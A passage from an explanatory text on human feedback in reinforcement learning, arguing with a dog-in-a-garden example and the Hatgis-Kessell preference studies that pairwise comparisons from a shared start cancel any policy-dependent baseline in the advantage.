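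- Optimal advantage: Q*(s,a) − V*(s)
- Current advantage: Q(s,a) − V(s), where both values depend on the agent's policy

In Fido's garden, the regret is 10 for trampling, 4 for the detour and 0 for the path, regardless of what he did yesterday. A trainer who used regret as feedback would always respond with −10, −4 and 0. This is a reward model with fixed values, and the expected-progress model reduces to it when g = 1. The preference studies therefore compare two fixed standards. Under either one, a trainer would have no reason to praise an improving dog and punish a steady one for the same step.

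Choices between pairs would be a poor way to detect policy-dependence in any case. When two actions start from the same place, the baseline drops out of the comparison:

A(s,a₁) − A(s,a₂) = Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂).

When an agent that used to trample takes the detour, an owner may be delighted or annoyed, but either way still prefers the path to the detour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues always showed pairs with the same starting point, so any baseline their participants had in mind would have canceled out.

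The agent's habits could still affect a person's choice by changing what they expect to happen after the segment ends. A clip that stops at the edge of the flowerbed is more worrying if the dog usually tramples the flowers. A researcher could test this by showing the same two clips to people who believe the dog is a novice and people who believe it is an expert. In the delivery game, participants saw a van with no record of good or bad driving.
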